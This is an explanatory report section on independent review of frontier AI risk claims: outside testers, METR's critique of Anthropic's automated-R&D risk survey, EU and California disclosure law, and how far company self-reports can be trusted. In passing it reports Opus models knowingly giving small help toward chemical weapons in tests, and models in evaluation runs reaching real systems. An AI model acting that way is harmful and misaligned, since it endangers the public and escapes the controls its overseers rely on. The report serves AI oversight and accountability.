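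For cyber, Irregular tested Astra on Irregular's private challenges, and AISI built Zero Energy without involving OpenAI in the design. Both organisations could give the model tasks that its developer had not seen, and they did not have to accept the developer's view of which targets were realistic.

Outside testers can examine only the version and settings they receive, and their results may come late. For example, AISI could not check GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and it published its Zero Energy results too late to inform OpenAI's decision to release Astra.

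Outside testers cannot detect some faults. During the eleven months when Anthropic's biological filters were off for contractors, anyone testing the public models would have found the filters working. To discover the gap, an outsider would have needed to see internal settings and know which groups used which route to the models. Testers also cannot find out by questioning a model how many people a company has exempted from its filters, or how well it vets them.

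Outside testing is also uneven. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, though it gave outside organisations a near-final version to test for other risks, including autonomous behaviour. Ho and Berg found that independent studies compared more models than the companies did (RAND's studies covered over 30 in total) but appeared less often, and some did not name the models.

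A tester who wants access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer. Anthropic says it may fund outside evaluations. These are both reasons to want testers whose funding and access do not depend on the company they are testing, though neither shows that any tester has softened a result.

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk argument

A reviewer can check a company's reasoning as well as its model. In May 2026 METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examined part of Anthropic's February report. That section covered the risk that AI models might automate research and speed it up dangerously, which is a different risk from misuse. METR did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and says it lacks expertise in those fields, so its findings neither support nor undermine Anthropic's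 misuse ratings.

Anthropic had rated the risk from automated research as very low. Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%.

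Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR thought that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result, though it saw no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone. The survey's wording may also have biased the result, since the questions in its key table were about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

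METR found a gap in the argument as well. Models that could not fully automate research might still run all the experiments while people chose the direction, and this could speed up progress enormously. Anthropic also had not given an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other sciences.

METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its rating of the risk as very low. METR still agreed with the rating, but for other reasons, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated an important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original report.

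Anthropic's known response was limited. METR expected the company to state that one employee had not answered directly and to add the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements. These corrections would fix how the report presented the survey, but METR's updated review, which assumed Anthropic would make both, kept its main criticisms of the reasoning.

Most of the problems with the survey became known because Anthropic had privately given METR the list of questions, an internal review and some results from monitoring its own research. A member of the public could have questioned the sample size, but not the answer options or a table heading. Similar access to the biology evidence would let a qualified reviewer examine the marking schemes and the experts' individual ratings.

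The arrangement also had weaknesses. METR began on 6 March and sent Anthropic its final versions just over seven weeks later. In the meantime, AISI had reported on Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review does not cover. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It did not veto or redact anything, but readers might not see a review that a company had blocked. In future, METR wants the company to be able to remove sensitive details but not block publication.

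### What the law requires

When review is voluntary, the company decides who sees what. Two sets of rules now limit that choice. Both build on the companies' own frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter commits signatories to evaluating their models with up-to-date methods, modeling how harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity in words or numbers. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified.

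Under the code, signatories give their fullest account to the EU's AI Office, sending it their framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk. This avoids giving dangerous details to attackers, but independent researchers then depend on the AI Office to ask hard questions.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they redacted and why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic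 risk.

SB 53 does not require developers to use an outside evaluator, and it does not set a level of acceptable risk or a method for estimating it. A developer could comply by publishing a weak but honest assessment. Each violation, including a violation of the developer's own framework, carries a fine of up to $1 million, about half of what the eight-week laboratory trial cost. The SaferAI researchers note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Because vague promises are harder to break, the law gives companies some reason to keep their promises vague.

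In June, Anthropic (2026) called on governments to require developers of the most capable models to test for catastrophic risks, use external evaluators and disclose the results. Requiring external evaluators would go further than SB 53. The value of this requirement would depend on whether evaluators could see internal evidence, because API access alone would not have revealed the filter gap.

### Judging the company's own account

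Ho and Berg argue that a company testing its own model has a reason to test or report too little, because a dangerous result can bring extra safety work. The company also chooses the elicitation method, the threshold and what to publish, so a favourable rating can result from many small decisions that each seem reasonable.

Companies have nevertheless published a good deal that makes them look bad. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical shortly before it wanted to release it. Anthropic corrected its own February rating in August, and The Next Web found no rival that had published a comparable account of failures in its own safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step. Readers could not have discovered this from the scores. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic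 warns* (2026), the February sabotage report said that two Opus models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests.

These admissions are good evidence that Anthropic does not hide every unfavourable result. The blogger behind thezvi had expected mistakes at least as serious as those in the August report, but had not expected the company to reveal them all. His opinion of Anthropic rose moderately, assuming it had not left out the worst mistakes.

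That assumption is hard to test. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and reported three previously unnoticed incidents in which models had reached real systems. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which models and period the runs covered and whether the company could now say there had been no other incidents. Without those answers, the count of three is hard to interpret.

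Admissions are also easier to make when they leave the overall conclusion intact. Anthropic's August corrections did not force it to withdraw a model. OpenAI's Critical rating hurt the company more because it delayed Astra, although a high capability score can also attract customers. A company has little to gain by exaggerating its own failures, so an unfavourable finding about safeguards is more convincing than an impressive finding about capability.

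Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of its August report, an unusual internal check. The model had access to company messages, documents and code, and finished in 24 minutes. Its review called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and argued that Anthropic could have described an incident in less detail instead of removing it entirely. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. The model could search more internal material than an outside reviewer normally sees, but Anthropic had built it and chosen what it could read, so its review could not replace an independent one.

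Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a goal of having credible, independent outsiders review the company's risk reports. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review and approve the choice of reviewer. The Trust did not request one for the August report, even though that report disclosed the filter gap.
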